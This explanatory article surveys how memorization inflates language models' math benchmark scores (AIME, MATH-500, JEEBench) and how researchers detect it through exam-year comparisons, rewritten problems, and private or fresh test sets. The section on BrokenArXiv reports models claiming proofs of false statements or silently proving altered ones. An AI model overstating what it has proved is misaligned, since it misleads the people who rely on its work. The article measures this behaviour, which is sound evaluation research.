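Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever raised its score. The same rewards usually had no effect on the scores of Llama or OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes lowered them.

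Wu and colleagues argue that the training brought out memorized answers. Clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability, could do this even with random rewards. If an update can raise a probability by at most a fifth of its current value, a token at 50% can rise only to 60%, but a token at 85% can rise to 100%, because its limit is 102%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and the model shifts towards the outputs it already gives high probability, which for a memorized problem means the right answer.

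To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, but random rewards did not reliably improve it. This fits the memory explanation, but long sums with decimal answers also differ greatly from contest problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

Shao and colleagues favor an explanation based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing its working as Python code, which it cannot run. Its MATH-500 answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more, and other ways of encouraging code also raised the score. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert wrote that much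 of the training's effect on these models was to make them use this approach more. This explanation is hard to separate from memorization, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen also wrote code when it answered from memory.

A third explanation is that much of the improvement never happened. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven papers of this kind with official or standardized results and found that most had understated the model's score before training. If a model was losing points to a poor prompt or the wrong answer format, training that only fixed the format would look like better reasoning. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* puts the disputed starting score at 49.4%, against 64.3% in other tests. From the higher score, random rewards would have added only 6.5 points, although the settings may not match exactly.

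Evidence from the original team supports part of this objection. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards did. But format alone doesn't easily explain the AIME results. The answer format is the same every year, yet rewards not based on correct answers changed the AIME 2025 score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points, compared with about 10 on AIME 2024. Memory would explain that difference, though it amounts to two or three answers out of 30.

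Later work has not settled the question. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and conclude that contamination can't be the whole explanation. They also calculate that clipping by itself provides no useful learning signal, and say it makes a model more confident but not always more accurate. They tested mainly on MATH-500, so results on newer problems would be more convincing. They cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made models worse.

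*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the models that it says switch them from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A better answer format or more use of code would produce the same change, so this method assumes memorization instead of testing for it.

The researchers agree on some practical consequences. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* accepts that gains from random rewards don't reflect improved ability. It recommends testing any new training method on several model families, with random rewards as a control. If a method raises Qwen's score no more than random rewards do, the gain is no evidence that the method works. Someone comparing only finished models can avoid the dispute by leaving out MATH and AIME 2024 when the comparison includes Qwen2.5, because its memorization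 of those problems is well documented regardless of what the random rewards did.

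## Comparing scores on older and newer exams

A model can't have memorized an exam written after its developers collected its training data. If it scores much lower on such an exam than on an older one of equal difficulty, memorization may have raised the older score. This comparison needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can run it on closed models too.

### How the method works

The tester gives the same model both exams under the same settings. The raw gap between the scores mixes memory with difficulty, because one year's paper may simply be harder. Human results can correct for that. Suppose a model scores 60% on the new exam, which is better than 85% of the human candidates, and that beating 85% of candidates on the old exam took only 55%. The model should then score about 55% on the old exam. If it scores 72%, the excess is 17 points. In general,

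$$\text{excess} = O - Q_{\text{old}}\big(F_{\text{new}}(N)\big)$$

where $O$ and $N$ are the model's scores on the old and new exams, $F_{\text{new}}(N)$ is the share of people who scored below $N$ on the new exam, and $Q_{\text{old}}$ gives the score that beats the same share on the old one.

The correction for difficulty between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is small. The encyclopedia article *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* gives mean human scores of 5.89 and 5.45 on the two 2024 papers and 6.16 and 6.24 on the two 2025 papers. These averages are about 38% for 2024 and 41% for 2025, so a model that has memorized neither exam should do slightly better on the newer one.

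The method depends on four assumptions:

- The model has not seen the new exam or close copies of its problems.
- A paper that is harder for people is harder for models by a similar amount.
- The human candidates were about equally strong in both years.
- The gap is too large to come from chance or from a difference in settings.

### Why a release date is a poor stand-in for a cut-off

Developers don't always publish a training cut-off, so testers often use the release date instead. If an exam took place after a developer released a model's weights, the model can't have trained on it, but it may have trained on an earlier exam. *Seirênes* (2026), a study of a training method, applies this rule to two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came out in September 2024, so AIME 2025 is a clean test for it. The Qwen3-2507 models came out in August 2025, so only AIME 2026 is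 certainly clean for both.

A release date after the exam is much weaker evidence about whether a model trained on the problems. A model released in August 2025 might have a 2024 cut-off and never have seen AIME 2025, or it might have trained on solutions from that spring. A stated cut-off may also not cover data that the developer added during later tuning.

It is also hard to tell whether a hosted model predates an exam, because a provider can change the model behind a name. *ScienceArena* (2026), which tests models on science olympiads, warns that a provider's published dates don't establish which version answered the questions. Among its 2025 exams, it found only one narrow case in which a stable release clearly came before the exam: Gemini 2.5 Pro was released on June 17, and the chemistry and physics olympiads were in July.

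If a model has already seen the newer exam, comparing its scores on older and newer exams can fail to reveal that it is relying on memory. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) describes this error in forecasts of whether cancer trials would finish. Even the newest trials had ended before Claude's training cut-off, yet its similar accuracy on older and newer trials looked like evidence against memory. Similarly, a model with a cut-off in spring 2026 may have seen both AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, so equal scores on the two would not show whether it was relying on memory.

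### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, using human score quantiles to correct for differences in difficulty. Most models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than expected from their 2025 scores. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded its expected score by nearly 60%. The gap was much smaller on HMMT. They conclude that AIME 2024 problems had contaminated the training data of most leading models, and that HMMT was less affected because it is less prominent and so less likely to be included.

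The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages are percentage points or relative differences, which matters a great deal for QwQ-32B-Preview. That model scored 33.3% on AIME 2025, so its expected score on AIME 2024 was probably around 30%. An excess of 60 points would mean a score near 90%, well above the 74.4% that OpenAI reported for o1 with one attempt. A relative excess of 60% would mean a score of about 48%. That gap of 18 points would not be unusual next to the other models' gaps, if those are in points. The general pattern is therefore better evidence than the QwQ-32B-Preview result.

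Several things besides memory could produce the pattern:

- **Choosing versions by score.** Developers may have kept the model versions that did best on AIME 2024.
- **Difficulty that people don't notice.** AIME 2025 may have had more problems of a kind that models find hard and students don't.
- **Chance.** For a model near 80%, the choice of 30 problems gives a standard error of about 7 points for each year and 10 for the difference. The human correction removes only the part of this that people and models share. Agreement among dozens of models adds less than it seems to, because they all took the same 60 problems.
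- **Unfinished answers.** If the newer problems need longer working, more responses may end without an answer.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model with a July 2024 cut-off scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. The model reached a final answer on 62.0% of the older problems but only 36.7% of the newer ones, and all its final answers on AIME 2025 were correct. On the older problems, it also got credit for 6.6% of its unfinished attempts, which the paper attributes to partly memorized answers. This credit added only about 2.5 points to the older score, but a model may also finish a problem sooner if the problem was in its training data, so memorization could explain part of the difference in finishing rates too.

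The HMMT comparison rules out causes that should affect both contests, such as a general weakness on new problems or a fault in how the testers ran the newer exams. It can't rule out a cause specific to the two AIME papers, or separate the effect of memory from that of choosing model versions by their AIME score. Direct evidence of memory has to come from other tests, such as those in which Qwen2.5 reproduced the endings of many AIME 2024 problems but few from 2025.

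### GPT-4 on the 2023 JEE paper

Arora and colleagues made a similar check on JEEBench. They tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could not have trained on the 2023 exam because the exam came out on June 4. Using step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote, GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 65 questions from 2023 and 0.396 on the 450 older ones. They concluded that contamination was low and that the full score reflected real ability.

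This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but 65 questions are too few to show that there was none. The standard error of the difference is about 0.06, as large as the gap. Older questions could have given GPT-4 no advantage, or one of more than 15 points.

Arora and colleagues also did not correct for difficulty. They note that some older exams were easier, especially the 2017 one, on which GPT-4 did much better. That would explain part of the gap even if GPT-4 had not memorized any questions. They suggested adding 40 to 50 new questions to JEEBench every year, which would have allowed the same check on later models, but the standard set still ends in 2023.

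### Comparisons that include AIME 2026

Few studies compare AIME 2025 with AIME 2026 under the same settings. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) is one of them, and reports scores by year with 16 attempts per problem. The table shows one model's results alongside the average human score.

| Exam | Model | Average human score | Difference |
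|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2023 | 57.3% | 29% | 28 points |
| AIME 2024 | 67.9% | 38% | 30 points |
| AIME 2025 | 52.5% | 41% | 11 points |
| AIME 2026 I | 56.7% | About 43% | 14 points |

The model's lead over the average student falls by more than half between 2024 and 2025, then changes little. Contamination of the older exams would produce this drop. Most of the 2023 problems overlapped with training or validation data used in the study, but none of the 2024 problems did, so any memorization of AIME 2024 would have to come from an earlier stage of training. Average scores correct for exam difficulty more crudely than matched quantiles do, and if students were better prepared in the later years, the table exaggerates the drop.

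In *AbridgeKV* (2026), six versions of a small model averaged 31.4% on AIME 2025 and 33.1% on AIME 2026, so scores did not drop on the newer exam. The study found no overlap between its fine-tuning questions and either exam. It also shows that a yearly difference can easily arise. Two versions that differed only in the random seed for their training data had significantly different scores on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with one version ahead on the first exam and the other ahead on the second.

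*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines AIME 2025 in another way. If models released after the exam had learned its problems, they should score higher on it than their MATH-500 results predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did score slightly higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The test could easily miss a modest effect because it sorts models by release date, and some of the later ones probably had training cut-offs before the exam. Newer models may also have inflated MATH-500 scores, which would raise their predicted AIME scores.

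*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) found a similar result for Vietnam's school-leaving exams. It compared models on the 2025 and 2026 exams in ten subjects, adjusted for student performance, and found no significant evidence that the older exams were easier for models. It treats this as a null result, not as proof that the models had never seen the 2025 exams.

The evidence for inflated scores is therefore much stronger for AIME 2024 than for AIME 2025. This may change as newer models train on data from 2025 and 2026.

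### New exams can contain old problems

A new exam can include problems that have been online for years. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's web research tool, Deep Research, to look for earlier versions of problems from the 2025 AIME and HMMT. They found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems.

The closest match is for Problem 1 of the AIME I, about the bases in which 17 divides 97. A question on Quora asks in what bases $b$ the number $b+7$ divides $9b+7$, which is the same problem once 17 and 97 are written in terms of $b$. The published list gives no dates, so someone could have posted this question after the exam.

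Other matches use the same method but have a different answer. Problem 5 is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once, and its match is about five-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 5 once. Having seen the five-digit problem would help with Problem 5, but the solver would still have to do a new calculation.

Balunovic and colleagues say that the eight problems are mostly easier ones and don't affect the overall results. The problems' positions in the exams support the first claim, since six are among the first seven questions and the other two are both tenth questions.

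How much a model can gain from having seen these eight problems depends on how many it would solve anyway. A model that would solve 95% of them can gain at most 1.3 percentage points on the whole exam, while one that would solve only 40% could gain up to 16. The claim is therefore safe for the leading models of 2025 but less safe for small ones. For small models, a tester should also report the score on the other 22 problems.

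Near-duplicates also make it harder to detect memorization of the older exam by comparing scores between years. They raise the score on the supposedly unseen exam, which narrows the gap between the two scores.

### What happens when the numbers change

Another approach is to keep the old exam but alter its problems. A model that can solve a problem should usually also solve it with different numbers, while a memorized answer will be wrong.

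In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn each problem into three parts: a text with blanks, a program that chooses values for the blanks and a program that calculates the answer. The second program had to return the original answer when given the original values. Six specialists with PhDs then solved the new AIME problems and found no errors. The table shows average scores for 16 models, with five attempts per problem.

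| Problems | Original | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

The controls are GSM8K, which is easy and widely known, and Beyond-AIME, which is hard and little used. If rewriting made problems harder in general, the Beyond-AIME score should have fallen too. Scores also fell about twice as much on AIME 2024 as on AIME 2025 when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the problems instead of GPT-5.

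On the original problems, models scored 5.3 points higher on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, although people found the 2025 papers slightly easier. On the new versions, models scored slightly higher on the 2025 problems, which matches the human results.

Altered problems can still be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. One AIME 2024 problem colors each corner of an octagon red or blue at random and asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. Every coloring with three or fewer blue corners works and none with more than four does, so only those with exactly four need careful counting. The new version uses a 12-sided polygon, for which colorings with four, five and six blue corners all need careful counting. Gemini 3 Pro solved the octagon problem but made a mistake on the new one, in the case of five blue corners. Cheng and colleagues describe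 this as reusing the structure of the old solution where it no longer applies, but the new problem also plainly needs a longer solution.

Researchers could help settle whether memory causes the drop by rewriting an exam that no model has seen and comparing scores on the original and rewritten problems. If memory is the cause, the scores should be the same. Cheng and colleagues propose this test but have not run it. Rewriting a full year's 30 AIME problems would cost roughly $330 at their rate of about $11 per problem.

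The drop varied widely between models. On AIME 2024, MiniMax M2 fell from 84.7% to 55.7%, while GPT-5.1's chat version fell only from 48.7% to 46.0%. GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. A ranking based on AIME 2024 can therefore be wrong even if nearly every model has seen the problems.

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) reports much larger drops, but its headline figures use a strict score that gives credit only if a model solves every version of a problem, of which there are up to five. Six models with 7 billion parameters lost an average of 58.8% of their AIME 2024 score and 72.9% of their AIME 2025 score. Even a model that had memorized nothing and solved each version 80% of the time would solve all five only 33% of the time if its errors were independent. The average score over the versions is a better test for contamination, and by that measure the same models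 lost 16% and 14%.

The next table averages their results for four stronger models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-235B, ByteDance's SEED-THINK and o4-mini at high effort.

| Exam | Original | Average over versions | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 87.6% | 83.5% | 73.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 84.8% | 78.3% | 64.6% |

Yao and colleagues found a larger average drop for AIME 2025 (6.5 points) than for AIME 2024 (4.0), the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found. They could alter only 24 of the 2024 problems and 25 of the 2025 ones, and the size of their sets suggests that they kept the rest unchanged, which would make both drops smaller. They also had no control set. The study by Cheng and colleagues is stronger, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat 14 points as the standard inflation of an AIME 2024 score.

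Changing the numbers also leaves the solution method intact, so a model that has memorized the method keeps its advantage. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) alters problems from MATH so that the old method fails, and finds that models have memorized more than exact wording. But the altered problems also require harder skills, so the drop in scores again reflects both memorization and difficulty.

### Four ways to keep a test clean

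| Defence | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test within days of a new exam | Models have almost no chance to train on it | Few problems, and the result covers only models that already exist |
| Alter old problems | New questions whenever they are needed | The difficulty may change, and the method stays familiar |
| Take problems from print | Less likely to be in web data | Slow to collect, and publishing the set ends the protection |
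| Keep the problems private | They stay out of public training data | Outsiders can't check the results |

Balunovic and colleagues test models within hours or at most a few days of a contest. A provider could in theory update a closed model in that time, but they argue that training takes much longer. Testing this soon leaves little time to find faults in the exam. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) checked every AIME 2026 answer against at least two sources and dropped one of the 30 problems because its published wording is in dispute.

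OlymMATH contains 350 problems collected by hand from printed publications and checked by experts. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, the OlymMATH paper, announces the online release of the problems, expert solutions and more than 582,000 model responses. Any model trained after that release may have had OlymMATH problems in its training data, just as it may have had problems from old AIME exams.

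Private sets stay useful longer but cost more. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract contributions. Balunovic and colleagues also object that the owner of a private set can give access to some companies and not others.

The newest public exam is the best choice for most testers because it is free and anyone can repeat the test. Altered versions of an older exam are a useful second check when a model's training cut-off is unknown.

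### A checklist for a published score

1. **Find the exam date.** AIME 2025 took place on February 6 and 12, 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a study of training methods for language agents. MAA gives February 5 and 11, 2026, for the following year. A score that pools two years, like the one from Vals AI, needs both dates.

2. **Find the training cut-off, including later tuning.** If the developer gives none, use the release date only to show that an exam is clean, never to show that a model has seen it.

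3. **Look for disclosure of the training data.** The useful details are the names of the training sets, how the developer removed test problems, and whether anyone used the exam to choose between versions of the model.

4. **Look for a score on a newer exam, from the same tester and with the same settings.** GPT-5 nano's 85.0% on AIME 2025 from Balunovic and colleagues and its 76.67% on AIME 2026 from Inspect Evals are not such a pair, because the reasoning settings apparently differed. If no comparable score exists, run the newer exam on both models in the comparison.

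5. **Correct for difficulty, then check the size of the gap.** On two exams of 30 problems each, a gap of ten points for one model is weak evidence. A similar gap on altered problems, or a successful completion test, makes it much stronger.

| What the checks show | How to read the score |
|---|---|
| The exam came after the release of fixed weights | Clean, apart from near-duplicates |
| The exam came after the stated cut-off but before release | Probably clean if the developer also discloses later tuning data |
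| The exam came before the cut-off, but the model does about as well on a newer, unseen one | Any inflation is probably small |
| The exam came before the cut-off, and the model does much worse on a newer, unseen one | Use the newer score |
| The exam came before the cut-off, and no newer score exists | Possibly inflated, so a poor basis for ranking models |

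## What near-perfect scores still tell you

The strongest models of late 2026 miss so few AIME problems that even a clean, carefully measured score no longer shows which is better. Small models' AIME scores still differ widely. A final-answer score, however high, doesn't show whether a model's reasoning is sound or whether it would get the same problem right again.

### Where the scores stand

On AIME 2025, Balunovic and colleagues measured 11.7% for GPT-4o, 81.7% for o1 and 95.0% for GPT-5. These scores equal about 3.5, 24.5 and 28.5 of the 30 problems, so most of the rise came with o1, the first reasoning model. They correctly warned that such contests might saturate as early as 2026.

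When Vals AI stopped running AIME on new models, the top score was 98.13%, or nine misses in 480 attempts, and eleven other models were within three points of it. MathArena has also retired AIME and HMMT. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 97% on both 2026 contests and concludes that the contests no longer separate the leading models.

Two sets of AIME 2026 scores illustrate the point. One is from MathArena and includes a 100% for Claude Opus 4.8, reported in the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026). The other is from the Chinese company Z.ai, which published it in the model card for its own GLM-5.2 (Hugging Face, *GLM 5.2 FP8*).

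| Model | MathArena | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98.3% |

The order reverses, although no score in the table is more than about 1.3 problems short of perfect. Z.ai gives its own model 99.2%.

Many developers still report AIME 2026. LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* (2026), a page that collects published scores, includes these from the developers' own reports:

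| Developer | Model | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Beam 1.0 | 97.7% |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 97.1% |
| Aleph Alpha | Kolibri-1 | 96.0% |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 95.7% |
| Microsoft | MAI-Thinking-1 | 94.5% |
| LG | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 92.3% |
| Sarvam | Sarvam-105B | 89.7% |

All seven scores fall within eight points of each other, or 2.4 problems. Sarvam's is the easiest to reproduce because the company gives its settings: temperature 1.0, no tools, 64 attempts per problem and up to 65,536 output tokens.

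### What the sets are still good for

Dekoninck and colleagues see two remaining uses for AIME and HMMT: testing smaller models and measuring the effect of new methods. Scores on the LLM Reference page go down to 29.3%, so models below the leaders still have plenty of room to improve. Small models also have room to improve on JEEBench, where they scored between 50% and 72% in 2025. Omni-MATH has enough problems to detect smaller effects of new methods.

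A training experiment needs a starting model that gets many problems wrong. For example, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* could not have found such a clear gain on its 60 AIME problems if the base model had started at 97%, because that would have left only about two problems' worth of errors to correct.

AIME can also detect a regression, meaning a loss of ability after a change that was meant to preserve it. One such change is compression, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 scored 96.7% with 16-bit numbers and 96.0% with 8-bit ones, a difference of a fifth of a problem. PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model much further, to about one bit per parameter in one version and three possible values per parameter in another. These versions scored 87.08% and 87.50%, compared with 93.33% for what appears to be the original.

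PrismML's three scores are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests at least eight attempts at each of the 30 problems. If so, the drop of about six points is more than twice its standard error on those problems, so the compression probably lowered the model's accuracy.

A model can pass this kind of check even when it is set up incorrectly. Dekoninck and colleagues reproduced Claude Opus 4.6's nearly perfect score on AIME 2026, but the model did badly on a harder set of contest problems because it kept running out of tokens. The cause was a missing setting, which Anthropic's software marked as outdated but the model still needed. I'd therefore make sure that any regression test includes a few problems that require very long working.

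Cost is another reason to keep running the exam. Four models in the Vals AI table have the same accuracy, 95.63%. The cost column below multiplies each model's tokens per problem by its price per output token.

| Model | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15,550 | 5 cents | 1 min 24 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21,500 | 6 cents | 5 min 23 s |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 28,710 | 13 cents | 5 min 0 s |
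| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23,050 | 58 cents | 4 min 56 s |

For problems like these, Gemini 3 Flash does the same work as Claude Opus 4.6 for about a twelfth of the price. That doesn't show whether it is as good at harder problems, but in one case from 2025 a cheaper model was. Grok 4 Fast, at $0.18 per contest, and Grok 4, at $7.56, both averaged about 90% on four final-answer contests. They also tied at 47.5% on Project Euler's much harder programming problems, where Grok 4 cost 21 times as much.

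### What a right answer leaves untested

In 2023, Arora and colleagues read GPT-4's working on JEEBench questions and found that only 20 of about 27 correct answers had sound reasoning throughout. A test that checks only the final answer would give full credit for all the correct answers. The sample is small, so the true share with sound reasoning could be anywhere from about 55% to 87%, and GPT-4 is a poor guide to current reasoning models.

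A model can also work out the right result and then give a wrong final answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to classify errors on very simple tasks. In 132 cases, mostly from small models, the error was a slip in a simple text procedure. In 42 of those, the response had reached the right result before giving a different final answer.

Proof contests test the argument directly, and models scored much lower on them in 2025. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on MathArena's four final-answer contests but got 16 of 42 points (38%) on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, three points short of a bronze medal. Grok 4 averaged 90.4% on the same contests but got 5 points at the olympiad, where many of its initial responses gave an answer with no explanation.

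Olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems, so these scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from having to write a proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It introduces IMO-Bench, a Google DeepMind benchmark that includes 400 olympiad problems with short answers and 60 that require proofs. The researchers altered the short-answer problems to make memorized answers less useful, and human experts marked the proofs.

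| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think, olympiad version | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The basic proofs are the most useful comparison. They go no higher than medium olympiad difficulty, while 115 of the 400 short-answer problems are in the hardest class. Four of these five models still did worse on the basic proofs than on the short answers, which suggests that writing a proof is harder than finding an answer. GPT-5 scored slightly lower than o4-mini on short answers but 21 points higher on basic proofs.

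Deep Think did better on basic proofs than on short answers, so the gap depends on the model. But Google DeepMind used both sets while developing Deep Think, which may have raised its scores.

### How far the gap has closed

The best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. Dekoninck and colleagues had three models mark each solution and then reviewed the marks by hand.

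Public models scored below 40% in MathArena's test on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, although unreleased systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level that year. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. An investor who gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, reported that each scored 42 out of 42.

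The best models can now write olympiad proofs in addition to finding answers. Slightly older models with almost equal AIME scores differed greatly in their proof scores, as this table shows. The AIME column comes from Vals AI and the proof column from Dekoninck and colleagues.

| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025 | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.13% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.67% | 95.2% |
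| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.63% | 47.0% |

The olympiad has only six problems, too few to rank models with similar scores. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 48 points apart on proofs, a gap that a tester could not have predicted from their AIME scores, which differed by one point.

### Being right once and being right every time

Pass@1 is an average, so it doesn't show how many problems a model solves on every attempt. Kelly and colleagues at Google designed Humanity's First Exam to measure this. It has 544 simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or rearranging letters by a rule. The tasks form 136 families, each with four versions of one task, and every model attempts each version six times.

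If $c$ of $n$ attempts are right, the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from them are all right is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A family's score is the product of this value, with $k=4$, across its four versions. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 attempts in a family right. Three versions have a value of 1. The fourth has five of six attempts right, so its value is $5/15 = 1/3$. The family scores 33%, although 96% of the attempts were right.

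The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on this stricter score. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on families.

Inconsistency doesn't explain all of this, because on average about half of the shortfall came from versions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. The tasks aren't a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed. People found them fairly easy but not trivial, answering 90.8% correctly when given one version from each family.

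The results apply only partly to AIME, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. In the mathematical and algorithmic families, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% even on the strict measure. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its score on those families from 97.5% to 55.1%, but reduced its score on the vision families by only three points.

A tester who already has several attempts at each AIME problem can calculate the strict score without running the model again. If Epoch AI's figures for the hardest AIME 2025 questions come from the same runs as the overall score, GPT-5's six misses fell on three to five problems. In that case, GPT-5 solved 25 to 27 of the 30 problems on every attempt, or 83% to 90%, compared with a pass@1 of 95.0%.

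### What MathArena tests now

MathArena first tried to replace AIME with harder contest problems. In August 2025, its researchers collected problems that four leading models had failed in every attempt. When they closely checked 24 candidates, half had faults that made them unsolvable for the models, because choosing problems that every model fails also selects broken ones. The other 12 became a set called Apex. According to Doroshenko, Claude Opus 4.8 took the lead on Apex in June 2026 with 81.25%.

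MathArena's three current tests use recent mathematics papers instead. A model extracts candidate problems from the papers, and a person reviews them.

- **ArXivMath** asks for a final answer, like AIME, but to a research question. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem.
- **BrokenArXiv** asks a model to try to prove a false statement. One example claims that some non-commutative group with an odd number of elements has a 1 in 17 chance that two randomly chosen elements commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter when they are combined.
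- **ArXivLean** asks for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One task is to prove that there are infinitely many different ways to arrange 840 equal spheres around a central one in 12 dimensions so that they all touch it.

ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv normally get a new edition every month, and each edition counts towards the current ranking for three months. ArXivLean changes quarterly. Models can run code on all three tests but have no internet access, so they can't look up the source papers. The table gives scores from the latest editions.

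| Model | ArXivMath, October | BrokenArXiv, October | ArXivLean, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

Scores on ArXivMath are already nearing 100%. An earlier abstract of *Beyond Benchmarks* reports a score of 74% for GPT-5.5 on research-level questions. MathArena made ArXivMath harder in August, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% on that month's edition. MathArena has used GPT-6.1 Sol to help prepare recent questions, which could bias the results. To check, Dekoninck and colleagues had three different models write 65 questions each. The four models they tested ranked in the same order on all three sets, with GPT-6.1 Sol first.

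BrokenArXiv adds a check on honesty by asking models to prove false statements. A response gets 3 points for recognizing that the statement is false, 2 for admitting that it has no complete proof or has changed the statement, 1 for proving a different statement without saying so, and 0 for claiming a proof. A model that always said it couldn't find a proof would therefore score 66.7%. Gemini 4 Argon scored far below that, although it beat Claude Opus 5.5 on ArXivMath. Anyone relying on Gemini's proofs would need to check them much more carefully than its ArXivMath score suggests.

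The best models now overstate what they can prove much less often. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, never claimed to have proved a false statement in its 168 responses to the August BrokenArXiv questions. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and reported being unable to prove it in the other 91, earning 82% of the available points. It also labeled all 13 of its wrong answers on ArXivMath as guesses.

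ArXivLean is the hardest of the three tests, and its scores don't depend on a model judge or lucky answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2%, equivalent to 25 of the 53 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8%, equivalent to 19. With one attempt per problem, a lead of six would be statistically significant only if GPT-6.1 Sol had solved nothing that Claude Opus 5.5 missed. The set includes only statements whose proofs a reviewer thinks can reasonably be written in Lean, because models scored close to zero without that filter. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that later versions could use open problems and ask for a proof of either the statement or its negation, so each solution would be a new mathematical result.
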